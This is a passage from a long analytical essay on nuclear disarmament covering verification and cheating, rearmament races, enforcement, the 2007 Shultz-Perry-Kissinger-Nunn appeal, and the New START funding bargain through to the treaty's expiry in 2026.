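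The American political scientist Charles Glaser makes this sensitivity to cheating his central objection in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). Nobody has a good way to find a warhead without knowing roughly where to look. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, or could sit at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make the success of hiding it doubtful.

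Inspectors can instead try to work out how much bomb material a country has ever made, and check that all of it is accounted for. In 1996 the physicist Steve Fetter estimated that such accounts would be uncertain by about 5 percent. That was enough material for about 5,000 weapons for the United States and Russia, about 100 for Britain, France or China, and about 5 for Israel or India. Governments have trouble accounting even for their own material. The US Department of Energy reported in 1996 that the country had made or acquired about 111 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s and could not account for 2.8 tonnes, enough for several hundred bombs. Most of the missing plutonium probably went into waste or never existed because estimates of reactor output were too high, but a foreign inspector would have to take that on trust.

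In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a direct reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) argues that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. Fetter's figures suggest otherwise, since material for 100 bombs is five times what the cheater in the example needs.

South Africa is the most encouraging case. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after secretly dismantling its six bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to work out how much uranium it had produced. The figures did not balance at first, but the inspectors eventually found no sign that any was missing. The government wanted them to succeed, and they had very little material to trace. A 5 percent error in South Africa's account would have amounted to less than half the uranium needed for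 one bomb.

Iraq is the discouraging case, because outsiders misjudged its nuclear programme twice. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit the sites it declared, while it secretly built a large programme to enrich uranium. The inspectors discovered this only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War of 1991. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Schelling mentions the suggestion that Saddam Hussein may have wanted people to think he had the bomb. In a disarmed world a false alarm like that could be nearly as dangerous as real cheating, because governments that believed it would have reason to start building nuclear weapons themselves.

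Whistle-blowers are a better protection in one of these situations than in the other. Suppose that everyone who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it each year. If 200 people know, there is about an 87 percent chance that somebody reports it within the year. If only ten know, the chance is about 10 percent. A government might need only ten people to guard a few warheads in a cave, but not to rebuild an arsenal. (The hidden warheads would need some attention as well. Many modern designs use tritium, a gas that decays by half about every twelve years, so a patient cheater would have to service them in secret or settle for cruder ones.)

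Some supporters of disarmament think doubt about who had kept warheads would help. A government tempted to reveal its 20 warheads and make demands would have to consider that its victim might have hidden some too. This is true, but only a government with little fear for its survival would rely on a rival's suspicion that it had cheated. Glaser expects governments to worry instead about a rival willing to take the chance.

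### A race to rebuild

Schelling had worried since 1962 that countries could rebuild nuclear weapons after disarming. *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2016) quotes a 1962 article in which he said that nothing short of "universal brain surgery" could erase the memory of how to make weapons. He concluded that total disarmament would depend on deterrence just as arms control did. Because disarmament could not remove the ability to fight a terrible war, it would have to remove the incentive.

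He added some history in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes at length. When the Second World War began, the United States was nearly disarmed by the standards of 1944. Almost none of the munitions its forces went on to use existed in September 1939, but this only delayed its part in the war. He thought that if one disarmed country could rebuild nuclear weapons faster than another, the difference "could be decisive". He compared their nuclear plants to the king in chess, the one piece that mattered.

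By 2009 he wanted to change what people meant by having the bomb. Asked whether Switzerland had an army, he would answer that it didn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought a country's nuclear power was best described by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two. India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less. On this view, countries in a world without nuclear weapons would still have such schedules, but the schedules would start later.

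Suppose every country needs *b* weeks to make its first bomb after deciding to, and the others notice a cheater's program *d* weeks after it starts. If they begin building at once, the cheater has its first bomb in week *b* and they have theirs in week *d* + *b*. The cheater's monopoly therefore lasts *d* weeks, the same length of time that its program went unnoticed. The others have *b* − *d* weeks of warning before the cheater's bomb is ready, or none if *d* is larger than *b*.

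| With *d* = 4 weeks | Slow rebuilding (*b* = 12) | Fast rebuilding (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Others notice | Week 4 | Week 4 |
| Cheater's first bomb | Week 12 | Week 2 |
| Others' first bomb | Week 16 | Week 6 |
| Length of the monopoly | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Warning before the cheater's first bomb | 8 weeks | None |

If every country is better prepared to rebuild its nuclear weapons, the first to cheat still has a monopoly for as long as before, but the others lose their warning. When rebuilding is slower, they have eight weeks to try threats, sanctions and negotiation and, if those fail, to bomb the weapons plant from the air. When rebuilding is fast, the cheater would already have had a bomb for two weeks before anyone noticed.

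Yet each country would have a reason to shorten the time it needs to build a bomb. Suppose both start at 12 weeks and country A quietly gets down to 6. If B now cheats, A notices in week 4 and has a bomb in week 10, two weeks before B does. If A cheats, it has a monopoly from week 6 to week 16. B can hardly accept that, so it gets down to 6 weeks as well. The monopoly is then back to 4 weeks, but the warning has shrunk from 8 weeks to 2. Schelling predicted much the same. He expected a "nervous world" in which perhaps a dozen countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with drills, secure communications and lists of each other's nuclear plants to attack.

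In his account, the winner of such a race might bomb its enemy's plants while it went on building, demand that the enemy let in its inspectors or saboteurs, or fire at the enemy's leaders and call for surrender. Any of these would count as self-defence. The one hopeful possibility he offered was a crash agreement under which every side rebuilt a small deterrent together, watched by the inspectors who had been policing the disarmament.

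A milder version of his story has already happened. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and faced a war with a much stronger coalition, it started rushing to build a single bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors checked only occasionally. It meant to finish within months, but the coalition's bombing interrupted the work. The inspectors learned of the project only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

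The arithmetic's weak point is that it treats *d* as fixed. Inspectors who lived at the plants might notice a diversion within days, and a slow, large effort would leave more traces than a quick one. Cutting *d* from four weeks to one shortens the monopoly to a week and adds three weeks of warning in the slow case. Supporters of abolition should therefore care a great deal about quick detection and be wary of anything that speeds up rebuilding.

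Knowledge is also less permanent than Schelling's joke about brain surgery implies. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that people learn by practice and pass on in person, and that these skills could fade if nobody used them. In the 2000s the United States found that it had forgotten how to make a material in one of its submarine warheads, and spent years working it out again. After a generation without weapons, *b* might be much longer than on the first day. But this loss of skill matters mainly for advanced designs. South Africa built a simple uranium bomb with a small team and no nuclear test. The hard part of making such a bomb is getting the uranium, and a country with a civilian enrichment plant has already done much of that work.

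### Factories as a deterrent

Jonathan Schell accepted that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and in his 1984 book *The Abolition* he proposed using that knowledge as a deterrent. Leaders would know in advance that breaking the agreement would gain them nothing lasting, because other countries would soon rearm. Schell wanted the agreement to let each country keep a defined degree of readiness to rebuild its weapons. Retaliation would take some weeks, so a false alarm or a moment of panic could not cause a nuclear war within hours.

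This is an advantage over missiles on short notice, but it has limits. Schell's deterrent works on a government that thinks past week 16, but may not work on one that expects to win between weeks 12 and 16. It fails completely if the cheater can use those weeks to destroy the factories meant to deter it. If the cheater makes a bomb a week, it will have four before its rival has one. Four bombs could be enough to destroy three bomb plants, though not twenty small workshops in different places. But a country with twenty workshops is harder to inspect, and looks to its neighbours as if it is preparing to cheat.

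Christopher Ford, an American envoy on nonproliferation under George W. Bush who is unenthusiastic about abolition, accepts that rebuilding in response to a cheater deserves consideration as a way to handle some of the problem. O'Hanlon (2012), a defence analyst at Brookings, goes further. He does not oppose abolition, but he insists that any treaty contain clear rules for when major powers may rearm after a violation. Such rules would spare governments from deciding in a panic whether rearming was lawful. They would also give every government a legal reason to keep its plans and staff up to date, which would shorten *b*.

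Michael Quinlan, formerly the British defence ministry's leading thinker on nuclear policy, doubted that the prospect of rebuilding nuclear weapons would prevent war. He thought it would require a "worldwide and long-sighted wisdom" on which nobody could prudently rely. Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, agreed that nobody could guarantee such wisdom, but replied that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires even more of it.

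### Who would stop the cheater

Sagan is more hopeful about enforcement. He thinks governments with large arsenals can be complacent about a new nuclear state because they expect to deter it. Without arsenals, they would all be frightened and more willing to impose sanctions or attack. This is one of the better arguments for abolition, though Sagan credits it to a 1998 article in which Glaser argued against abolition. Glaser still thinks the risk is high, because governments might notice too late or each wait for another to act.

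The record so far is mixed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody attacked it. RSIS (2008), a school of international studies in Singapore, quotes an American official who asked what good a strike would be "if it leaves their capability untouched". But in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Both attackers have nuclear weapons, so having an arsenal does not always make a government complacent. For months afterwards, the IAEA could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs with some further enrichment. Conventional bombs can wreck a plant and lengthen *b*, but inspectors still have to find the material.

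Governments would also have to agree that someone had cheated. Bernard Baruch wanted to take the veto away from the great powers in 1946 for this reason, but the Soviet Union refused. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can still veto action against itself. If they kept that right, enforcement would fall to whoever was willing to attack without the council's approval, and an unauthorised raid on a rival's nuclear plants was one of Schelling's fears. The country attacked would see such a raid as the start of a war, even though the attacker would consider it law enforcement.

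Perkovich and Acton take enforcement seriously in their 2008 study *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, and worry about civilian industry as much as about hidden bombs. Sagan quotes their warning that if states cannot agree how to regulate the plants that make nuclear fuel, abolition "may not prove possible". Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, feared that another 20 or 30 states would soon be able to make a weapon in a very short time. Countries that had given up their arsenals would then face rivals that had never owned a bomb but could build one just as fast. Sagan wants countries without nuclear weapons to accept limits on these plants as part of their own duty to disarm. They have been reluctant, because many see the limits as one more restriction that the nuclear powers escaped.

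Bollfrass goes further, arguing that a few bombs would be of little use. He draws on Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear strategy, who argues that destroying cities has never won a war. Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the American Civil War ended when they surrounded the Confederate armies. Bollfrass adds that the major powers in a disarmed world would already have accepted this reasoning, since otherwise they would not have disarmed. He says they would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

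There is some support for the claim in the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1948 communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the American monopoly prevented neither. But a government that wants to coerce a smaller neighbour doesn't have to defeat an army. It has to persuade the neighbour that a disputed province isn't worth its capital. RSIS also points out that in 1969 Soviet leaders considered attacking China's rudimentary arsenal and held back, although theirs was vastly larger. A few bombs evidently impressed them. (To be fair to Bollfrass, it is easier to scare someone out of attacking you than into giving something up.)

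His argument is also hard to reconcile with Sagan's. If a handful of bombs is of little use, governments have less reason to go to war to stop a country from building one. If governments would be frightened enough to enforce the ban together, they must think a handful of bombs is very useful. A defender of abolition can rely on either claim, but should not rely heavily on both.

Enforcement by conventional weapons favours the countries that have the most of them. Margaret Thatcher opposed abolition in 1986 because she thought the Soviet Union would gain. Today Pakistan could make the same objection about India, and North Korea about the United States. Pakistan and North Korea might therefore refuse to disarm however good the inspectors were.

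### The risk of keeping the weapons

Schelling complained that advocates of abolition never asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than one with some. He gave less attention to how long the present arrangement would last. He noted that the world had gone more than 63 years without a nuclear attack, and he listed wars that nuclear-armed states had fought without using their weapons, including some they lost. He credited deterrence and a strong taboo. But if the taboo was strong enough to restrain the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, it might also restrain the winner of a rearmament race. Schelling could have replied that neither superpower was fighting for survival, and neither faced an enemy that would have a bomb in four weeks. That is a fair answer, but it makes the danger depend on a war for survival between major powers, which would be at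 least as dangerous if they had their arsenals ready.

Sagan insists on comparing the risks of a world without nuclear weapons with the risks of a world that keeps them. He also doubts that a world with today's nine nuclear powers is the right comparison, because he thinks that if they refuse to disarm, more countries will eventually get the bomb, some of them with poor control over it. Glaser doubts that American or Russian disarmament would change many minds abroad, since countries mostly want nuclear weapons because of their neighbours.

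Sagan debated this in *The National Interest* in 2010 with Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who had long been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz held that the weapons had kept the great powers from fighting one another and that abolition would bring back the danger of large conventional wars. Sagan replied that a system that depended on everyone's caution would sooner or later fail because of accidents, theft by terrorists or reckless leaders. Waltz relied on the record since 1945, but there is no record for the future Sagan described, with more nuclear states and less experienced ones.

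A world without nuclear weapons could be less stable than today's and still be less dangerous, as some invented numbers show. If today's arsenals create a 1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, the average is 5 million deaths a year. Without arsenals, suppose the chance of nuclear use is five times higher, but only a few bombs are available, so 2 million people die. That averages 100,000 deaths a year. An added 0.5 percent yearly chance of a conventional war that kills 60 million, roughly as many as the Second World War, brings another 300,000. The average without arsenals is then 400,000 deaths a year, far below 5 million, even though nuclear weapons are used five times as often.

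On these figures, the two options are equally dangerous when the yearly chance of the large war is 0.08 percent, or about 1 in 1,250. Below that, keeping the weapons is safer. Nobody knows the real figure. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, has called for formal studies of how likely deterrence is to fail. In Stanford Magazine's *How Risky Is Deterrence*, he compares the present risk to living among thousands of nuclear power plants. Such studies would help, though they would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The example also favors abolition by assuming that a war in a world without nuclear weapons would involve only a few bombs. If the fighting went on for a year, both sides could build hundreds.

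Glaser has another objection, which doesn't depend on any of these numbers. The major powers would disarm only if they were confident that their relations would stay excellent. But if relations were that good, they wouldn't fight a nuclear war anyway, so disarmament would gain them little. It might even do harm, since in every small quarrel they would wonder who could rebuild faster. This argument is partly right, but it leaves out bombs stolen by terrorists, which are just as dangerous when governments are friends. Relations can also go bad again while the arsenals are still there, as they did between Russia and the United States after the friendly 1990s. Glaser would reply that countries would least want to be in a race to rebuild when relations have gone bad.

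His preferred alternative is small arsenals, which avoid the problem of the 20 hidden warheads. Andrei Gromyko made a similar proposal in 1962, offering to let both superpowers keep a limited number of missiles until late in the process of complete disarmament. Small forces must be very hard to destroy, because they have no spares. Perkovich observes that it is mostly Americans, and perhaps Russians, who think low numbers are unstable, while most nuclear-armed states already have small arsenals. Schelling said in 2009 that he was unsure who was working on such questions. *Stability at Low Numbers* (Reppy and Kelleher 2019) has since re-examined deterrence theory to see what a transition to low numbers, and perhaps to zero, would require.

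Rejecting abolition as unstable requires believing that a cheater could evade detection for long enough to matter, that a handful of bombs would then be decisive, and that deterrence will keep working at least as well as it has. The evidence for the first belief is good for hidden warheads but weaker for rebuilding, and the third is mostly an extrapolation. The case for abolition can allow for some cheating. It holds if governments could detect rebuilding early and would act together against it, or if the worst war after abolition would be so much smaller than the worst war today that some instability is worth accepting. The second argument also requires that abolition lead to few additional conventional wars and that somebody stop any rearmament before it goes far.

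None of this justifies keeping thousands of warheads. Schelling thought drastic reductions made such obvious sense that they might not need extensive analysis, and Glaser wanted the United States, which now has about 5,000 warheads, to keep between several dozen and a couple of hundred.

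## The 2007 appeal for abolition and the New START bargain

Most strategists who thought a disarmed world would be unstable still wanted smaller arsenals. On 4 January 2007, four men who had helped run American deterrence went further and called, in *The Wall Street Journal*, for a world free of nuclear weapons. George Shultz had been with Reagan at Reykjavik, and Henry Kissinger had negotiated SALT I. William Perry had been President Clinton's defense secretary, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reprints the article and three that followed it.

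The four thought deterrence had worked between two careful and lucky superpowers but would work less well from then on. A state attacked by terrorists with a stolen bomb would have no country to retaliate against. New nuclear states lacked the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that the superpowers had built up over decades. More nuclear states would also mean more pairs of possible enemies, since two states make one pair and nine make 36, though most of those pairs have no quarrel. In 1961 Kissinger had wanted an equilibrium between two retaliatory forces, but he now doubted that anyone could keep one among so many. Experienced nuclear states could make mistakes too. The four pointed out in their second article that in August 2007 an American military aircraft carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and that for 36 hours nobody knew the warheads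 were missing.

The appeal came out of a conference at Stanford on the vision that Reagan and Gorbachev had brought to Reykjavik. Its endorsers included Admiral William Crowe, who had warned Reagan in 1986 about abolishing ballistic missiles too quickly. A year later the four reported general support from Frank Carlucci, who had sent Reagan the Joint Chiefs' $390 billion estimate, and from Melvin Laird, who had demanded new weapons in return for SALT I. Most of these people had left office and would never have to carry out the plan. But Rose Gottemoeller, who endorsed the second article in 2008, became the chief American negotiator of New START the following year.

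### A new goal and familiar steps

The four wanted the leaders of the nuclear-armed states to work together toward abolition. They listed eight steps: longer warning times before a launch, substantially smaller forces, no short-range weapons designed for forward bases, a ratified test ban, better security for bomb material, international control of uranium enrichment, an end to making material for weapons, and more effort to settle regional conflicts.

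Almost all of this was ordinary arms control. In the 1960s, Alva Myrdal had already wanted the test ban and the end of production. Someone who expected to rely on deterrence permanently could have supported every step. The 2008 list was even more modest and began with an extension of the main provisions of START I. The four gave no date for abolition and didn't explain how to get from a few hundred warheads to none. They compared abolition to a mountaintop that nobody could yet see, and wanted governments to climb until it came into view.

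In 2007, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn argued that other countries would not see steps toward disarmament and tighter nuclear controls as "fair or urgent" without the goal of abolition. They also argued that nobody would believe in the goal without those steps. They were thinking mainly of countries without nuclear weapons, which would have to accept stricter inspections and limits on their enrichment plants. On this argument, abolition is a useful goal even for someone who doubts that it will ever happen, but only while other governments think the Americans mean it, and they would stop thinking so once they noticed that the nuclear powers were keeping their arsenals.

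The abolitionist David Krieger (2007) was delighted by the appeal and, in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, found it amazing less for its proposal than for the people making it. Disarmament had rarely been a subject for "polite Washington conversation", according to an article posted by the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Robbins, in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, recalled that James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had accused Reagan of "casual utopianism" after Reykjavik, a charge that would be hard to make against these four.

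### The critics

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and John Deutch, a former head of the CIA, replied in the same newspaper that November. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* quotes their main claims. They argued that countries seek nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons will make them safer, so an American promise to disarm in the distant future would have "no direct effect" on them. Pursuing abolition could also weaken a deterrent that still protected the United States. They accepted cuts to the lowest number that deterrence required, which they thought was probably well below the 8,000 or so weapons the country then had.

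The Federation found this inconsistent with the usual defence of the American arsenal, which is that its protection keeps countries like Japan from building their own bombs. If so, American nuclear policy does affect what other countries decide. That is a fair point, but it supports Brown and Deutch as much as it undermines them, because Japan might respond to American disarmament by arming itself. The Federation was more convincing about terrorists, who would most likely get a bomb by stealing one, or the material for one, from a government's weapons programme. Smaller programmes would leave less to steal. The Federation also guessed that deterrence needed ten or twenty weapons, and offered to wait a year before asking for zero if the United States first cut its arsenal to about a dozen.

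The record up to 2007 mostly supported Brown and Deutch's doubt that other countries would follow an American example. The world's arsenals had shrunk by more than half since 1986, yet India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs in those years. South Africa gave up its weapons in the same period, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet ones they had inherited, but all four did so for reasons of their own. David objected more broadly in *The Dangerous Fantasy of a Nuclear-Free World* that the way nations behave, beginning with the Soviet rejection of the American plan of 1946, showed that nobody could eliminate the weapons in the world as it is.

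### Global Zero and the Prague speech

Global Zero, a campaign founded in Paris in December 2008, set the deadline that the four had left out. Under the plan it published in 2009, the United States and Russia would cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each by 2018 and 500 by 2021. The other nuclear-armed states would freeze their arsenals, then reduce them in proportion. All the nuclear-armed states would sign a treaty by 2023 and dismantle their last warheads by 2030. The timetable lets anyone check the campaign's progress, and at the beginning of 2026 Russia and the United States still had more than 5,000 warheads each, about five times the 2018 target.

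Barack Obama adopted the goal of abolition but not Global Zero's deadline. Perry was one of the advisers who persuaded him to make reducing nuclear weapons part of his 2008 campaign, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear weapons free world*. In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. In *Speech by President Barack Obama*, he gave much the same reasons as the four: the threat of global nuclear war had gone down, but the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up. He thought the goal might not be reached in his lifetime, although he was 47 and Global Zero's deadline would arrive before he turned 70.

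The Arms Control Association (2009) called Obama's speech stirring. In it, he also promised that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep a "safe, secure and effective arsenal" to deter its enemies and defend its allies. The promise is compatible with abolition by agreement, since a country can keep its weapons until everyone gives them up together. But every nuclear-armed government can make the same promise, and if they all do, none of them has to disarm first.

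It also had the more immediate effect of giving people who wanted more money for the arsenal a presidential statement to quote. Warheads and the factories that service them wear out, so keeping an arsenal effective costs money. In a January 2010 article, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", the four statesmen themselves called for urgent investment in the three weapons laboratories and the production plants, as a commission under Perry and Schlesinger had recommended the year before. They cited scientific advisers who had found that existing methods could extend the life of the current warheads for decades, but who worried that the laboratories were losing skilled staff. They added that the same expertise would be needed to verify a world without nuclear weapons.

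### Sixty-seven votes

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START on 8 April 2010. It allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and the treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons. When the two governments first exchanged figures in 2011, the United States had 1,800 warheads under these rules and Russia had 1,537, so Russia was already below the limit. The treaty's main value was bringing back inspections, which had stopped when START I expired in December 2009.

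The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator voted. By December the Democrats and their allies had 58 votes, so they needed nine Republicans. From January, after their losses in the midterm elections, they would have 53 and need 14. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican, had been bargaining since the summer. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010) reported in August that he wanted up to $10 billion more for modernising the arsenal, though he denied setting a price. In November the White House offered $4.1 billion, but he remained noncommittal, according to The Moscow Times (2010).

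On 20 December Obama wrote to Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, that he now expected to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the weapons complex, meaning the laboratories and plants that maintain the warheads. He would pursue the programme for as long as he was president. The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) prints the letter alongside Alexander's reasons for voting yes. The treaty left the country with "enough nuclear warheads to blow any attacker to kingdom come", and the money would make sure that they worked. (One of the two big new plants in the programme was to be in Tennessee.)

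The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour, and attached conditions, which are listed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). If Congress failed to fund the ten-year plan, the president would have to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty was still in the American interest. He also had to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the long-range force: the bombers and their cruise missiles, the land-based missiles, and the submarines and their missiles.

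Kyl voted no. The Moscow Times (2010) quoted him comparing the American negotiators to a man who tells a car dealer that he won't leave without buying a car. But he had won the extra money and a condition about the new plants, and other Republican senators could cite both as reasons to vote yes. With three senators absent, the treaty needed 65 votes, only seven of them from Republicans. If the money persuaded six or fewer of the 13 Republicans who voted yes, the treaty would have passed without it, but the White House could not have known that beforehand.

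### How much the bargain cost

| Ten years of spending on the weapons complex | Total |
|---|---|
| Spending held at the 2010 level of $6.4 billion a year | $64 billion |
| The first proposal, according to five former Republican secretaries of state | $70 billion |
| The administration's plan of May 2010 | $80 billion |
| The plan of November 2010 | over $85 billion |

The five former secretaries, who included Kissinger and Shultz, gave Kyl much of the credit for the increase from $70 billion to $84 billion. In his letter, Obama measured the increase from the May plan, so only about $5 billion was added during the public bargaining. The bargain therefore probably accounts for between 6 and 17 percent of the $84 billion pledge. Two days before he signed the treaty that April, Obama had already said in a statement (White House, 2010) that he was seeking substantial investments in the complex.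 He may have done so partly because he expected Republicans to demand them.

Kyl said the need had nothing to do with the treaty. In the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Modified* (2010), he described buildings that dated from 1942 and a leaking roof at Los Alamos that had to be replaced even though the building was due to close. He also complained that a quarter of the new $4.1 billion would go to unfunded pensions. The official in charge of the programme agreed that the work was essential whether or not the Senate approved the treaty.

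Kyl did not get everything he had bargained for either. Like the Catholic bishops, the senators had set conditions they had no good way to enforce. The president had to certify only that he intended to speed up the two new plants, and in February 2012 the administration postponed the one at Los Alamos for at least five years. It later dropped the design.

Total spending on nuclear forces has since grown enormously. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimates the cost of the next ten years every two years:

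| Years covered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | $348 billion |
| 2017–2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019–2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021–2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023–2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025–2034 | $946 billion |

The $85 billion pledged in 2010 covered only the weapons complex, while the $946 billion in the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) also includes the Pentagon's missiles, submarines, bombers and warning systems. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that the price of the treaty rose elevenfold. Militarnyi's *The USA's Nuclear Weapons Will Cost Nearly $1 Trillion* breaks down the later figure, with $72 billion going to modernising the complex's facilities and equipment.

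The estimates also rise because each one drops two early years and adds two later ones, when more of the new weapons are in production, and because they are not adjusted for inflation. The latest includes $129 billion for likely overruns, but Landay, who covered the report for Reuters, writes that it omits the 81 percent overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile. Spending on the warheads themselves has also far exceeded the 2010 plan, which projected less than $10 billion for the weapons complex in 2020. Defense Daily reports that a House committee's bill for 2027 would cap the weapons agency's budget at $32 billion, though the agency also does other work, such as building submarine reactors.

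Most of this would have happened without New START. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2023 to 2032* explains that for several decades the United States had extended the life of its old weapons instead of building new ones. Its land-based missiles entered service in 1970 and its submarines in the 1980s, so they would have worn out with or without a treaty.

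However, the age of the weapons only forced the government to choose between refurbishing, replacing and retiring them. In its condition, the Senate asked the president to rule out retiring any of the three parts of the force. Perry proposed scrapping the land-based missiles in 2016. The bargain may have made that harder to suggest, since a president who had certified the opposite would have had to explain the change. It can't have mattered very much, because the next two presidents, who had made no such certification, also chose to replace all three parts.

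The bargain did not silence everyone who would normally have opposed the spending, though abolitionists might expect it to have done so. Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat with long-standing doubts about nuclear weapons, signed a letter with Alexander in 2010 promising to fund the programme in full. A few years later she led the Senate opposition to the new nuclear cruise missile, but lost.

### The authors' later conditions

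The four statesmen's language changed too. In March 2011 they still wanted to end reliance on nuclear deterrence, and argued that this reliance was encouraging, "or at least excusing", the spread of nuclear weapons. But they wrote that America must keep a reliable arsenal as long as other countries had nuclear weapons, and accepted that some countries would keep theirs until regional conflicts were settled.

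By 2013 Kissinger, Shultz, Perry, and Nunn had set conditions for going below New START's limits. *Next Steps in Reducing Nuclear Risks* required strict reciprocity, proven verification, and "adequate and stable funding" for the arsenal. In 2007 the goal of abolition was supposed to lend urgency to the cuts, but further cuts now depended on funding the weapons that remained. There is a sound reason for this, which Kyl had also given: the fewer warheads a country has, the more it matters that each one works. An abolitionist could reply that, by this reasoning, the weapons laboratories would need funding most just before the last warhead was eliminated.

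They had asked for money for the laboratories seven months before Kyl named his terms, and in 2013 they were still asking Washington and Moscow to stop keeping some of their missiles ready to launch at short notice, so it would be unfair to say that he had converted them.

### The end of the treaty

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range weapons without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

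Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The six months ran out in August, when a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

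Russian officials blame Washington. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state media, quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative at the UN in Geneva, as saying that the Americans now felt they had a free hand. He said they had not spoken of increasing their warheads outright, but had confirmed that they were ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again. Gatilov is not a neutral witness, but the United States could do this, because New START never limited stored warheads. The United States finished reducing its silo missiles to one warhead each in 2014. Adding warheads to them now would recreate the missiles that arms controllers consider most dangerous in a crisis.

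In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Donald Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction among the subjects of their declaration, along with energy and UN reform. The three repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on limits. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much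 smaller than the other two.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Reuters that the sentence was positive but that "we need action on disarmament diplomacy". Arms controllers conclude from 2026 that the limits and inspections were worth having, and that the two governments should restore what they can without waiting for China. They can also argue, with good evidence, that the United States would have bought most of its new weapons even without New START, so it would have spent about the same amount and had several hundred fewer inspections.

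Abolitionists can answer that the two halves of the bargain did not last equally long. The treaty's limits held for fifteen years, while the navy expects to keep the new missile submarines into the 2080s. In his Prague speech, Obama promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons and to keep an effective arsenal until then, but the United States only ever budgeted for the arsenal.

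## The ban treaty and the step-by-step approach since 2010

Most countries have never had nuclear weapons, and they agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them in return for the disarmament talks promised in Article VI. After forty years of waiting, these countries began to disagree about whether to keep pursuing disarmament with the nuclear-armed states or to proceed without them.

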